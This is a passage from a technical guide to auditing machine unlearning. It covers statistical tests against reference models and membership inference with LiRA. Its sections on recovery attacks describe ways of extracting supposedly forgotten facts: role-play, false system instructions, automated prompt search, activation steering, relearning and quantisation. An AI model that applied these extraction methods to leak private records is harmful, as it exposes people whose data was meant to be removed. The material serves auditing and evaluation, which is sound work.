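The same gap looks like excellent forgetting with 40 questions and complete failure with 400. Suppose the reference model has a Truth Ratio below 0.8 on 10 of 40 questions and the unlearned model on 22. If the difference is no larger at any other value, the gap is 12/40, or 0.30, and the p-value is about 0.054. The unlearned model passes, although it favours the correct answer on 12 more questions than a model that never saw the data. A provider that wants to pass therefore has a reason to keep the test short. Forget Quality scores are also not comparable between forget sets of different sizes.

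To support a claim that the models match, the auditor has to decide beforehand how large a gap is tolerable, then ask enough questions to rule out a larger one. If the observed gap is 0.05, ruling out a true gap above 0.10 takes roughly 1,500 questions, nearly four times the number in TOFU's largest forget set.

The usual p-value also assumes that the two collections are independent, but both models answer the same questions. A question that is easy to guess tends to have a low Truth Ratio in both, which makes the collections more alike than independent ones would be. The p-value is therefore likely to be too high, which favours the provider. There are also 20 questions about each author, so a test with 40 questions covers only two authors.

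The test also doesn't account for which question produced which Truth Ratio. Suppose the reference model has low ratios on ten questions because it guesses well, and the unlearned model has equally low ratios on ten other questions because it still remembers those facts. The two sets of ratios can be identical, giving a p-value of 1, despite the ten remembered facts. An auditor can detect this by comparing the models question by question. A second reference model, trained with a different random seed, shows how much two models normally differ on a single question when neither has seen the data.

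*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compared unlearned models with reference models on the original answers and on reworded ones, and found that Forget Quality depended strongly on the wording. One likely reason is that unlearning methods usually train on the original wording and change its probability most. The auditor should calculate the result for both wordings of the answers, even before testing whether reworded questions bring the information back.

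### Honest retraining can fail the test

Comparison with a reference model can also wrongly fail an honest provider. Training involves chance, so two models retrained on the same retain set will differ, and an auditor with a single reference model can't tell whether a difference comes from the forgotten data or from chance. If the models are small enough, the auditor can produce many by unlearning and many by retraining, then compare the two groups with a two-sample test. If both procedures produce the same distribution of models, a test at the 5% level will wrongly fail the provider only about 5% of the time.

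But the provider and the auditor may not use the same training settings. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and chose ten random pictures as the forget set. Two of their procedures retrained the classifier from scratch without those pictures. One made 5 passes through the data instead of the reference procedure's 10, and the other processed 256 pictures at a time instead of 128. Neither classifier could have learned anything from the ten pictures, yet a standard two-sample test rejected both as different from the reference every time.

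The test detected a real difference, but it came from the training settings. Ribero and colleagues would ideally ask whether the unlearned model could have come from honest retraining under some choice of settings, but nobody has a practical test for that yet.

### Measuring the difference between two groups of models

A two-sample test needs a measure of how different the two groups are. Ribero and colleagues developed tests for a family of measures called f-divergences. Take any output, and let r be its probability under the unlearning procedure divided by its probability under the reference procedure. If the procedures are identical, r is 1 for every output. An f-divergence turns each r into a penalty f(r), which is zero at r = 1, and averages the penalties:

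D = sum over all outputs of (probability under the reference procedure) × f(r)

The choice of f determines which differences count most. Suppose 3% of the unlearned models and 1% of the reference models give some unusual output, so r is 3 for that output. For all other outputs together, r is 97/99, or about 0.98.

| Measure | f(r) | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | r × ln r | 0.013 |
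| Chi-squared divergence | (r − 1)² | 0.040 |
| Hockey-stick divergence, ε = 0.1 | max(r − e^ε, 0) | 0.019 |
| Hockey-stick divergence, ε = 1.1 | max(r − e^ε, 0) | 0 |

The chi-squared divergence gives extra weight to outputs that have become much more common. The hockey-stick divergence counts only outputs whose ratio exceeds e^ε, and its value is the smallest δ for which the unlearning procedure satisfies the first inequality of (ε,δ)-indistinguishability. Swapping the procedures gives the δ for the second inequality, so the auditor can use this divergence to test a declared ε directly.

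An older measure, maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, starts from the similarity of outputs. The similarity is 1 for identical outputs and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average similarity within group A + average similarity within group B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If the groups come from the same distribution, outputs are as similar across groups as within them, and the result is about zero. In tests on artificial data, MMD was best at detecting broad, smooth changes, while a version of the chi-squared divergence was better at finding a small, narrow anomaly. No measure was best in every case, so Ribero and colleagues also built a test that combines several.

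### Closer to the original or to the retrained model?

To avoid failing honest providers, Ribero and colleagues propose a relative test with three groups of models: original, unlearned and retrained. The test starts from the assumption that unlearning worked, which it expresses as

MMD(unlearned, retrained) ≤ MMD(unlearned, original)

The auditor rejects the claim only if the unlearned models are closer to the original models than to those from the reference procedure, by more than chance would explain. Models that were actually retrained without the data, but with different settings, should pass because they should still be closer to the reference procedure's models than to models trained on all the data.

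The experiment used 5,000 models from each procedure, in ten groups of 500. The table shows how many of the ten runs led to rejection.

| Procedure | Two-sample test with MMD | Hockey-stick test, ε = 0.1 | Relative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pruning | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Random labelling | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Retraining with half as many passes | 10 | 10 | 0 |
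| Retraining with a larger batch | 10 | 4 | 0 |

Pruning removes the neurons most active on the forget set. Random labelling trains the model on the forget set with random labels, then fine-tunes it on the retain set. Random labelling was the only approximate method to pass the relative test.

A small tolerance did not solve the original problem. With ε = 0.1, the hockey-stick test still rejected the shorter retraining every time, but it rejected pruning and Selective Synaptic Dampening only once in ten runs. A regularised test based on the KL divergence was weak even with no tolerance. It never rejected pruning, which MMD rejected in every run. If a provider reports that a test found no difference, the auditor should ask whether that test can detect a model known to have kept the data.

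The ranking of the unlearning methods deserves little weight. Ribero and colleagues used simplified versions of the methods, did not tune their settings, and modified only the last two layers of the network. They say that a ranking would require more careful implementations. Ten runs is also a small sample. If the relative test wrongly rejected a quarter of honest retrainings, it would still have about a 6% chance of rejecting none in ten.

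*New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026), a Google Research post, presents the f-divergences and the relative test as one framework. In the paper, however, the relative test uses only MMD, because nobody has yet worked out the statistics for a three-group version with f-divergences. The relative test therefore has the same weakness as MMD at detecting narrow differences, and may miss a record that the model leaks only in response to one unusual query.

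The relative test is also easy to pass. If the original model is at 0 on a line and the retrained model is at 1, an unlearned model at 0.51 passes, although nearly half of the distance remains. A badly damaged model can be far from both and still pass if it is slightly closer to the retrained one. Because the test is based on the assumption that unlearning succeeded, an auditor with few models will often lack the evidence to reject that assumption. The auditor should therefore report the unlearned model's distances from both the original and retrained models, along with the relative result.

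Unlearning may not be able to produce a model that exactly matches one retrained without the data. Ribero and colleagues cite Yu and colleagues (2025), who showed that gradient-based unlearning cannot be equivalent to retraining if it ignores the path the original training took. A sensitive enough two-sample test could then always find a difference between the two models. This favours a relative or approximate standard, but the provider has to declare which one it means.

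The main obstacle is the computation needed to train thousands of large language models, although training thousands of small classifiers is feasible. Maini and colleagues rejected a similar proposal from a 2023 unlearning competition, which called for more than 500 copies of the model. An auditor can run the relative test on a small model with public pictures, but that tests only the procedure, at small scale.

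### Tests without a retrained model

*Has Approximate Machine Unlearning been evaluated properly?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists six unlearning methods whose developers all compared the result with a retrained model. Most auditors of a commercial model cannot make this comparison, so Wang and colleagues instead compare the original and unlearned models' outputs on each record. They note that the auditor, unlike an attacker, already knows that the record was in the original training data and must decide whether it can now safely be called forgotten.

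For an auditor, unlike an attacker, the most serious error is to declare a record forgotten when it still influences the model. Suppose a provider says it has unlearned 1,000 records, but 100 of them still influence the model. An attacker's membership test, tuned to give few false positives, might detect only 20 of the 100. An auditor who treated every undetected record as forgotten would wrongly clear the other 80. The auditor's test should instead make few errors when it declares a record forgotten, even if it leaves many records undecided.

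Sun, Wei and Zou (2026), in *SMI*, find a further problem with membership tests. They prove that unlearned records occupy different positions in a model's feature space (its internal description of each input) than records it never saw. A membership test can therefore classify a record as unseen even though its features differ from those of unseen records, which makes audits based on such tests too optimistic. Their alternative estimates what share of the unlearned records' features matches those of unseen records, and repeats the estimate on many random resamples of the data to measure its uncertainty. The method trains no extra models, but the auditor needs access to the features.

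Zhang, Li and colleagues presented their subset independence test at the ICLR conference in 2026. It judges a whole group of records at once:

1. The auditor takes, for example, 1,000 records from the forget set and splits them at random into two halves.
2. The auditor runs both halves through the unlearned model and records the activity in one of its last layers.
3. A statistic called HSIC measures the dependence between the halves. It is high if, whenever two records in the first half are similar, the records in the same positions in the second half tend to be similar too. The auditor shuffles the second half 200 times to get 200 values.
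4. The auditor repeats this for records that the model certainly trained on and for records that it certainly did not.
5. The forget set passes if its values are closer to those of the records that the model never trained on.

The test is based on the idea that training on a group of records links the model's responses to them, because every record helped shape the same weights. On models trained from scratch, the test usually separated the two kinds of group, but its accuracy varied. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, is 1 for a perfect test and about 0.5 for guessing. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the training data removed, a ResNet-18 network gave scores of 0.88 for groups of 400 records and 0.97 for groups of 2,000. On a simpler network, the scores were 0.61 and 0.82 for the same group sizes.

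There is some doubt about why the test works. The records have no natural partners, so each record in one half is paired at random with a record in the other. Averaged over all possible pairings, HSIC depends only on how widely the model spreads out the records within each half. The test may therefore detect that a model separates its training examples more sharply than new ones, rather than any link between particular records. This would not change the accuracy figures, but it would make the result less independent of ordinary membership tests than the name suggests.

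Zhang and colleagues applied the test to four unlearning methods on ResNet-18, drawing 100 groups of 1,000 pictures from the forget set. The last column shows how many of these groups looked, based on the model's final layer, as if the model had never trained on them.

| Method | Forgotten pictures labelled correctly | Success rate of a membership test | Groups judged never trained on |
|---|---|---|---|
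| Retraining from scratch | 93% | 0.30 | 87% |
| Random labelling | 99% | 0.29 | 84% |
| SalUn | 99% | 0.29 | 52% |
| Sparsity | 91% | 0.42 | 51% |
| Unroll | 99% | 0.30 | 3% |

SalUn changes only the weights that matter most to the forget set, Sparsity pushes many weights to zero, and Unroll is meant to reverse the weight changes that the records caused. The membership test gave Unroll the same score as retraining, but the subset test classified nearly all of Unroll's groups as still in the training data. This disagreement is the strongest argument for using the new subset test.

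Random labelling passed the subset test, as it had passed the relative test. But the model correctly labelled 99% of both the forgotten and the retained pictures, whereas the retrained model correctly labelled 93% of the forgotten ones. In this respect, the model still behaved as if the forgotten pictures were training data. An auditor who had only the subset test would have missed this, so its result should be read alongside the accuracy figures. The result for Sparsity means little, because on that model the test could not reliably separate groups whose status Zhang and colleagues knew. The test misjudged 13% of groups even on the retrained model, so a single failed group doesn't prove that unlearning failed.

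The test needs no retrained model and no labels, but it does need a good deal else:

- access to the model's outputs as numbers, or to its internal activity
- several hundred records to be forgotten, which rules out most individual deletion requests
- two comparison groups, one from the training data and one that the model never saw, both similar to the forget set
- a model that has trained for long enough, since the test was often close to guessing on models saved after a tenth of their training

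An auditor can supply public pictures for all three groups if two of the groups go into the original training run. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the test may not distinguish deliberate unlearning from ordinary forgetting caused by further training. This may not matter for a privacy claim about the model's present behaviour, but it does matter if the provider declares that it ran a particular unlearning procedure.

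### Proof of ignorance

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Machine Unlearning*, base their audit on a proof of ignorance, meaning evidence that a model holds no information about the records. Their method needs neither a retrained model nor many shadow models, which auditors train to imitate the model under test. It also does not require changes to the original training, so auditors could use it on existing models. Without a retrained model for comparison, however, auditors have to assume that they can recognise ignorance from the model's behaviour alone.

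Ye and colleagues tested ten unlearning methods on six datasets. Methods based on retraining or fine-tuning could pass. Methods that degrade the model on the forget set, such as gradient ascent, failed and also damaged the model. Methods that calculate a correction from the curvature of the loss failed too, even when they had a formal certificate. Such certificates may have a large ε or rest on assumptions that deep networks do not meet.

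The favourable result for fine-tuning conflicts with the relative test, which rejected fine-tuning in all ten runs. The two audits measure different things, so a model can lack usable knowledge of ten pictures and still be closer to the original model than to a retrained one. Ribero and colleagues also fine-tuned only the last layers, which may have left more of the original training in place. Until someone runs both audits on the same models, a provider that relies on fine-tuning should not cite only the audit it passes.

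Ye and colleagues also report that methods based on retraining and fine-tuning could pass the audit even when the target data remained in the original dataset. This would be unsurprising if the provider had kept the records on file but left them out of the new training, because an audit of a model's knowledge does not cover the provider's storage. It would be more serious if the new training still included the records, because a model that had just trained on them would then pass. That is possible for records that leave little trace in the model, such as one ordinary photograph among thousands of similar ones.

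Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, explain why inspecting the finished model cannot show whether a record was unlearned. Because different datasets can produce the same model, a provider could claim to have unlearned a record without changing the model. They conclude that the only unlearning claim an auditor can check is that the provider used a particular algorithm designed for outside scrutiny.

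An auditor can test claims about a model's behaviour whatever its training history. But if the model behaves as if it had never seen the records, that does not show that the provider has deleted them. If they are still in the dataset, a model that passes the test in March may learn them again when the provider retrains it in June. The auditor therefore has to check the stored data separately and repeat the test after each training run.

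## Can the forgotten information still be recovered?

Most comparisons between an unlearned model and a reference model use plain questions. The two models may match because the information is gone, or because plain questions no longer bring it out. To find out which, auditors attack the unlearned model by rewording the questions, training the model further or compressing it, then check whether the information returns.

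### Absent or only out of reach?

Information is absent if no attack gets more of it out of the unlearned model than out of a model that never trained on it. Some unlearning methods are not designed to meet this standard. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) leaves the original model unchanged and uses two small helper models to correct its predictions while it writes. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) trains an add-on that the provider can switch off to get the original model back, and presents this as an advantage because it makes a deletion easy to undo. Both methods may protect the information from people who can only send questions, but anyone who obtains the original weights has all of it.

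Whether a successful attack contradicts the provider's claim depends on the declared goal.

| Declared goal | Result that contradicts it |
|---|---|
| The model does not give the information in reply to a stated list of questions | A leak on one of those questions |
| People who can query the model cannot extract the information | Rewording gets more out of it than out of a reference model |
| The model is as ignorant as one that never trained on the data | Any attack, including further training or compression, gets more out of it than out of a reference model |

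The first goal promises only that certain questions will fail. The third promises absence.

### Eight ways to reword a question

Gupta and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights on all 200 of TOFU's invented authors and then applied six unlearning methods. Two of the methods, SPUL and ICUL, change only the model's input. ICUL adds sample questions to the prompt, including the forgotten question with a wrong answer. Both methods scored below 0.01 on Forget Quality when there were 20 authors to forget, so the researchers did not attack them.

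The other four methods change the weights: NPO, a simplified version called SimNPO, RMU, and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. When there were two authors to forget, their Forget Quality was between 0.765 and 0.999, so by this measure the resulting models behaved much like one that had never seen those authors.

A second language model then rewrote the 40 questions about these authors in eight ways and revised attempts that failed. A third model, the judge, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed. A score above 0.2 counted as a leak. The table gives the percentage of responses that leaked.

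| Type of rewording | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 75.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Appeal to authority | 82.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| False system instructions | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Direct request | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Hypothetical situation | 80.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| Multiple choice | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
| Completing a text | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
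| Step-by-step reasoning | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
| Average | 72.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 84.3 |

The "unprotected base model" leaked in 87.5% of cases, so unlearning appears to have made little difference. Microsoft Research's post about the study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

The row for direct requests is odd, though. These requests are close to plain questions, yet the models leaked information in about 80% of cases. If the models behaved like one that had never seen the authors, these requests should not have revealed so much. Either a slight change of wording undoes the unlearning, or the judge also counts answers that reveal nothing as leaks.

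### Does the judge detect leaks?

One of the researchers read ten of the 1,280 responses without knowing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with the judge on seven. The ten were chosen to cover all the methods and types of rewording, so seven out of ten is not an estimate of the judge's accuracy. But the three disagreements show how the judge goes wrong.

One question was what an author's parents did for a living. The correct answer is that his father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The model answered that they were an architect and a journalist, and the judge scored this 0.739. Both occupations are wrong, but eleven of the fourteen words in the correct answer also appear in the model's answer, in the same order. Gupta and colleagues support the judge by noting that its scores have a correlation of 0.924 with word overlap across all the responses. But word overlap is also high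 for wrong answers like this one, so the correlation can't rule out that the judge scores them too highly.

The other two disagreements were close to the threshold. A response that fully disclosed a personal detail scored 0.190 and passed as safe, while an invented claim that a novelist writes about computer programming scored 0.213 and counted as a leak. Because the invented claim scored higher than the real disclosure, no threshold could have classified both correctly.

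The most important figure that Gupta and colleagues do not report is the score of a reference model that never saw the two authors, although Forget Quality already requires results from such a model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues trained a reference model of the same size without data about those two authors, and its answers to the plain questions had an average word overlap of 0.409 with the correct ones. Since the judge's scores follow word overlap closely, many of those answers would probably have counted as leaks.

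They also report judge scores for reference models on another benchmark, KnowUndo, where the judge rated leakage from 0 (none) to 2 (full). The reference models averaged 0.96 on questions about copyrighted books and 0.95 on private information, while the models that had trained on the data averaged 1.50 and 1.82. So a model can score about half the maximum without having trained on the forget set, perhaps because it knows a famous book from elsewhere or guesses well.

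With a reference model, the auditor can calculate how much of the recoverable information is left:

share remaining = (unlearned model's leak rate − reference model's) / (original model's leak rate − reference model's)

NPO leaked in 72.8% of cases. If the reference model leaked in 5%, the share remaining would be 67.8/82.5, or about 82%. At 60%, it would be 12.8/27.5, or about 47%. If the reference model also leaked in 72.8%, the attack would have found no trace of the forgotten data.

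This calculation assumes 87.5% is the rate for the model that had learned about all the authors, which is the natural reading. But the paper doesn't define "unprotected base model", and elsewhere it uses "base language model" for Llama 3.2 before it saw any of the authors. If it means that model here, the 87.5% would itself be the missing control, and the attacks would have shown nothing.

The individual responses are better evidence than the percentages. Of the six leaks that the human reader confirmed, four contain details that an uninformed model would be unlikely to guess, such as a particular literary prize, and three of those repeat the correct answer word for word. They came from the models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and AltPO, so these models did retain information. The example that the paper highlights is weak, because a model could guess from the name Al-Kuwaiti that the author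 was born in Kuwait City.

RMU had the highest leak rate, but the evidence against it is weaker. Two of its three responses in the sample were made-up claims about computer programming, and the third mostly elaborated on a fact already given in the question.

Asking each of the 40 questions in eight ways produces more responses, but it can't show whether information about people other than these two authors would be equally easy to recover.

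### Thousands of attempts per question

The attacks follow the method in *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026). An attacking language model writes many versions of a question, the unlearned model answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The attacking model then improves the most successful versions, for up to five rounds and 4,220 attempts per question.

Their judge was stricter, requiring a person's full name, the exact word for one-word answers, and a very close paraphrase for longer ones. The next table shows the percentage of 400 questions about 20 forgotten authors for which a model with 1 billion weights leaked the answer. The last column repeats the averages from the eight types of rewording.

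| Method | Plain question | 1,000 answers without improving the question | Full search | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 2.00 | 45.25 | 60.00 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 1.50 | 13.25 | 30.00 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.25 | 1.75 | 16.50 | 84.3 |

The search recovered much more of the forgotten information than plain questions, which recovered almost none. Two methods that train the model to say "I don't know" leaked at most 0.5% under plain questions but 22% under the search. Gradient difference leaked least, at 8.25%, but that model had answered at least one plain question with only punctuation and line breaks, so some of its resistance may be due to damage to the model.

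RMU leaked the least of the four methods in this study and the most in the other. The studies used different models and numbers of authors, but the difference between their judges probably explains much of the reversal, because the judge with the looser standard for a leak seems to have counted made-up answers from RMU-trained models as leaks.

The name of a method is also a poor guide to what a particular model has forgotten. The SimNPO model in Gupta and colleagues' tests had a Forget Quality of 0.999. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues applied SimNPO to a model of the same size with the same 40 questions, and the resulting model still gave the original answers an average probability of 0.92. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *UnlearningSoup* that small changes to a method's settings can change the result dramatically, and that good settings often fail on another model or dataset. An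 auditor therefore has to attack the provider's own model rather than rely on published results for the method.

A large search needs a control even if the judge never makes a mistake, because a large enough search can get a correct answer from a model that never knew it. Suppose a model that knows nothing about an author names her birthplace correctly once in 1,000 answers. If the attempts are independent, it has a better than 98% chance of naming it at least once in 4,220. Rybak and colleagues argue that no attack that uses only prompts should reliably recover what a model has truly forgotten. To distinguish recovery from chance, the auditor should run the whole search on a reference model, with the same number of attempts.

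The attacking model can also reveal the answer in its questions. It receives the correct answer to direct its search and is instructed not to reveal it, but in one published example it named the city where the author grew up, which was part of the hidden answer. The auditor can remove questions that contain the answer, or use an attacking model without access to it.

Some test questions are unsuitable for an automated judge. The correct answer to one question was that there is no public information on whether an author is working on a new book. A refusal looks much like this answer, and the judge classified an invented book title as a leak.

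### The same questions in other languages

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without trying to trick the model. Only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, about 3% in French, 2.5% in Chinese, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

This result may be less reassuring than it looks because the measure was different. An answer counted as a leak if its word overlap with the correct answer (ROUGE-L) was above 0.3. Even an accurate reply in Japanese would share hardly any words with a correct answer in English, and the paper does not mention translating the answers back. The rate for German was exactly 10% with all four unlearning methods, possibly because the same few answers share names or similar words with the English.

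The low rate also seems to conflict with Lizzo and Heck's result, where the model passed in English but failed in Hindi. An auditor should have someone who speaks the language, or a judge tested in that language, compare the facts in each answer. The reference model should answer the same translated questions.

### Attacks with access to the model's internal activity

*Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that applies several audits to the same unlearned models. It includes six unlearning methods, three sets of questions and five prompt-based audits. Some of these audits add instructions or related examples to the prompt, and others use an algorithm to search for text that makes the model answer.

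The framework adds a sixth audit, which requires access to the model's internal activity:

1. The auditor adds random noise to the numbers that represent the forgotten name in a question, and repeats this several times.
2. At each layer, the auditor averages the model's activity over the noisy versions and subtracts the average from its activity on the original question. The difference represents the model's reaction to the name.
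3. The auditor uses this difference to alter the model's activity while it answers, to see whether the forgotten information appears.

No single audit worked best in every case. On 35 questions about Harry Potter, unlearning had lowered a model's average word overlap with the correct answers from 0.97 to 0.57, and an instruction to obey the user raised it to 0.78. In another experiment, a Llama 3 model had learned to refuse questions about 30 real people, and the same instruction raised its score from 0.46 to 0.81, slightly above its score of 0.79 before unlearning. When gradient ascent was used to remove information about the same people, the instruction lowered the score from 0.27 to 0.16, but one of the search algorithms raised it to 0.44 and the internal audit raised it to 0.54. An auditor who tried only the instruction would have missed the remaining information.

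Recovered memory alone can't explain some of the audit's scores. For a model unlearned with NPO, the internal audit produced a score of 0.94, although the original model had scored only 0.79 on the plain questions. The audit may make answers longer or change their form, which can increase word overlap. The auditor would have to run the audit on the original model too, and on a reference model where one exists, to separate this effect from recovery. A reference model usually doesn't exist for famous people, because it is hard to train a large model on everything except the facts about them.

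### Is the model remembering or learning again?

In a relearning test, the auditor trains the unlearned model on some or all of the forgotten data and measures how quickly the information returns. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues trained their unlearned models for one pass over the forget set. Their main score, which combines forgetting with general usefulness, then fell by 69% on average and by 61% for PDU, the strongest competing method.

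These figures do not show that either method left the information in the model, because a model that has never seen a customer's records can also learn them in one pass. The study doesn't report how a reference model responded to the same training, so nobody can tell how much of the loss came from remembering and how much from learning. The experiment also used only one random seed.

The control is to give a reference model exactly the same training, with the same examples, order and settings, and to test both models at the same points:

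excess after t steps = unlearned model's score after t steps − reference model's score after t steps

Suppose the unlearned model answers 70% of the questions correctly after ten training steps, and the reference model answers 50%. The 20-point gap suggests that the unlearned model still held something that helped it learn. If both models answer 50% correctly, the test has found no evidence of this.

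The auditor should compare the models' scores after relearning, not how much each score rose. Before relearning, the unlearned BLADE model had a word overlap of only 0.015 with the forgotten answers, because it often replied to the questions with meaningless text. The reference model's overlap was 0.409. If both reached 0.80, the BLADE model's score would have risen by almost 0.8 and the reference model's by about 0.4. The BLADE model's larger rise would come entirely from its lower starting point, though it would look like recovered memory.

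A stricter version trains both models on half of the facts about each person and tests them on the other half, so the training can't supply the answers directly. The reference model is still necessary, because learning that an author grew up in Karachi makes it easier to guess which language she speaks.

The provider may also restore information by accident when it fine-tunes the model for another purpose. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on unrelated data had this effect. For an auditor, training on unrelated data is a cleaner test than training on the forget set. If the new data has nothing to do with a customer and the model starts to give her phone number, it can't have learned the number from that data.

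Relearning tests cannot replace attacks with prompts. Rybak and colleagues trained two unlearned models on a small amount of the forgotten material about hazardous biology, and both relearned it similarly. But their prompt search succeeded on 60% of the questions with the model unlearned by NPO and 33% with the SimNPO model. For questions about invented authors, the search succeeded more often with the SimNPO model.

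### Compression can undo small changes

Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which rounds similar weights to the same value. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. Suppose neighbouring values are 0.02 apart. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.113 to 0.111, both round to 0.12, so compression undoes the change. If this happens to enough weights, the compressed model may give the forgotten answers again. Unlearning methods that change the weights as little as possible, to protect other knowledge, are the most vulnerable.

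Chen and colleagues and Rybak and colleagues both cite earlier research in which quantisation, a form of compression, made unlearning fail, though their own experiments test other attacks. The size of the effect probably depends on the compression method, as it did when Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that compressed models lost corrected facts. The auditor should therefore test the compressed version that users will receive. Because compression can also change a model's answers for other reasons, the original and reference models should be compressed in the same way. If the unlearned model scores closer to the original after both are compressed than before, information has probably returned.

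### Does a deletion claim have to withstand every attack?

A provider can object that these tests check for more than it promised. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that relearning defeats their method, but point out that an attacker would need both the model's weights and the original forget data. Someone who already has a customer's records gains little by teaching them to the model again. The objection is reasonable if the provider keeps the weights private and declared only that users could not extract the records, because the relearning result does not contradict that claim.

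The objection that an attacker would already need the data to make the model relearn it carries less weight if the provider declared that the model behaves as if it had never trained on the records. Relearning can then measure what the model still holds, whether or not anyone would attack it this way. An attacker may also have only part of the data and want the rest. Even without an attacker, the provider's own fine-tuning or compression can bring information back.

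Using a reference model also means the provider only has to show that the same attack recovers no more information from its model than from the reference model.

The declaration should state what kind of access and how many recovery attempts it assumes. If the provider later publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, a claim that assumed only query access needs new tests.

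## How much can still be inferred about the people in the data?

A model's outputs may show that a record was in the training data even if nobody can recover the record's contents. This alone can do harm. For example, if a hospital trained a model only on notes from HIV patients, anyone who finds out that a woman's notes were included learns her diagnosis. An auditor testing a privacy claim therefore uses membership inference as well as attempts to recover the information.

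### A score, a threshold and two error rates

A membership test has three steps:

1. The auditor gives every record a score. The simplest score is the model's loss on the record with a minus sign, because training lowers the loss on the records it uses.
2. The auditor chooses a threshold and guesses that the records with scores above it were in the training data.
3. The auditor checks the guesses on records whose history is known. The true positive rate is the share of training records that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unseen records that it flags.

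An unlearning audit uses the forget set in place of the training records. If the unlearning worked, the test flags forgotten and unseen records about equally often at every threshold.

Suppose a provider has unlearned the records of 100 patients, and an attacker has a list of 10,000 people that includes them. One test flags 60% of the patients and 40% of the others. That is about 4,000 people, of whom only 60 are patients, so the test reveals little about any of them. A second test flags 5% of the patients and 0.01% of the others, which is about six people, five of them patients. Yet the first test has the higher AUC, a measure that averages over all thresholds. Its AUC is about 0.6, while the second test's is only 0.525 if that test can do no better than chance on the people it doesn't flag.

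### Why the average can look safe

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 and kept another 25,000 for testing. The plain loss test, which treats low loss as a sign that a picture was in the training data, was correct 60% of the time. That figure makes the leak look more serious than it was, because the test was good only at recognising unseen pictures. The 1% of pictures with the highest loss were all unseen, but only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss, which the test rated most likely to be training pictures, had been used in training.

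The opposite case is worse for the people in the data. An attack that identifies one training record in a thousand with certainty and guesses at random on the rest would have an AUC of 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5, or 0.5005. The paper's figure of about 0.51 is too high. An auditor who rounded to two decimal places would report chance performance, 0.50, even though the attack exposes 1,000 people in a dataset of a million.

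Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low, fixed false positive rate, such as 0.1%. The table shows how using this metric changes the ranking of three attacks on CIFAR-10 models.

| Attack | Correct guesses | True positives at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| An older attack that makes confident guesses only about unusual pictures | 53.5% | 2.2% |
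| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The older attack has the lowest average accuracy of the three, but it identifies some training pictures with few false alarms, which the plain loss test cannot do.

### Judging each record by its own standard

The plain loss test fails because some records are easier than others. A clear picture of a ship has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, takes this into account:

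1. The auditor trains many shadow models, typically 256, on random halves of similar data, so that each record is in the training data of about half of them.
2. For each shadow model, the auditor takes the probability p that it gives to the record's correct label and calculates ln(p / (1 − p)). These values roughly follow a bell curve, while the probabilities themselves do not.
3. For each record, the auditor fits one bell curve to the values from the models that trained on it and another to the values from the models that did not.
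4. The auditor calculates the same value for the model under test. The score is the height of the first curve at that value divided by the height of the second.

Suppose the model under test gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 for each of two pictures, which becomes a value of about 4.6. For an unusual picture, the shadow models average 5 when trained on it and 2 when not. With a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is about 27, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easy picture, the averages are 5.5 and 5, and with the same standard deviation the ratio is about 0.7, which is weak evidence against membership. The plain loss test would treat the two pictures alike because the model has the same loss on both.

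According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no test finds more true positives at a given false positive rate than one based on the true likelihood ratio. LiRA only estimates that ratio, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that the attack may be weaker when the values do not follow a bell curve.

LiRA also has an offline version, which uses only shadow models that did not train on the record being tested. The auditor can train these models before knowing which records to test. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the offline version found at most a fifth fewer training records than the full attack with the same number of models.

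### Attacking an unlearned model

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) adapts LiRA to unlearning. In this version, U-LiRA, the first group of shadow models has trained on the record and then unlearned it, so the attack looks for any traces left by that particular unlearning method. This takes a lot of computation. According to *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), the original experiment used 256 models, each of which unlearned 40 different sets of 20 pictures, for a total of 10,240 unlearning runs.

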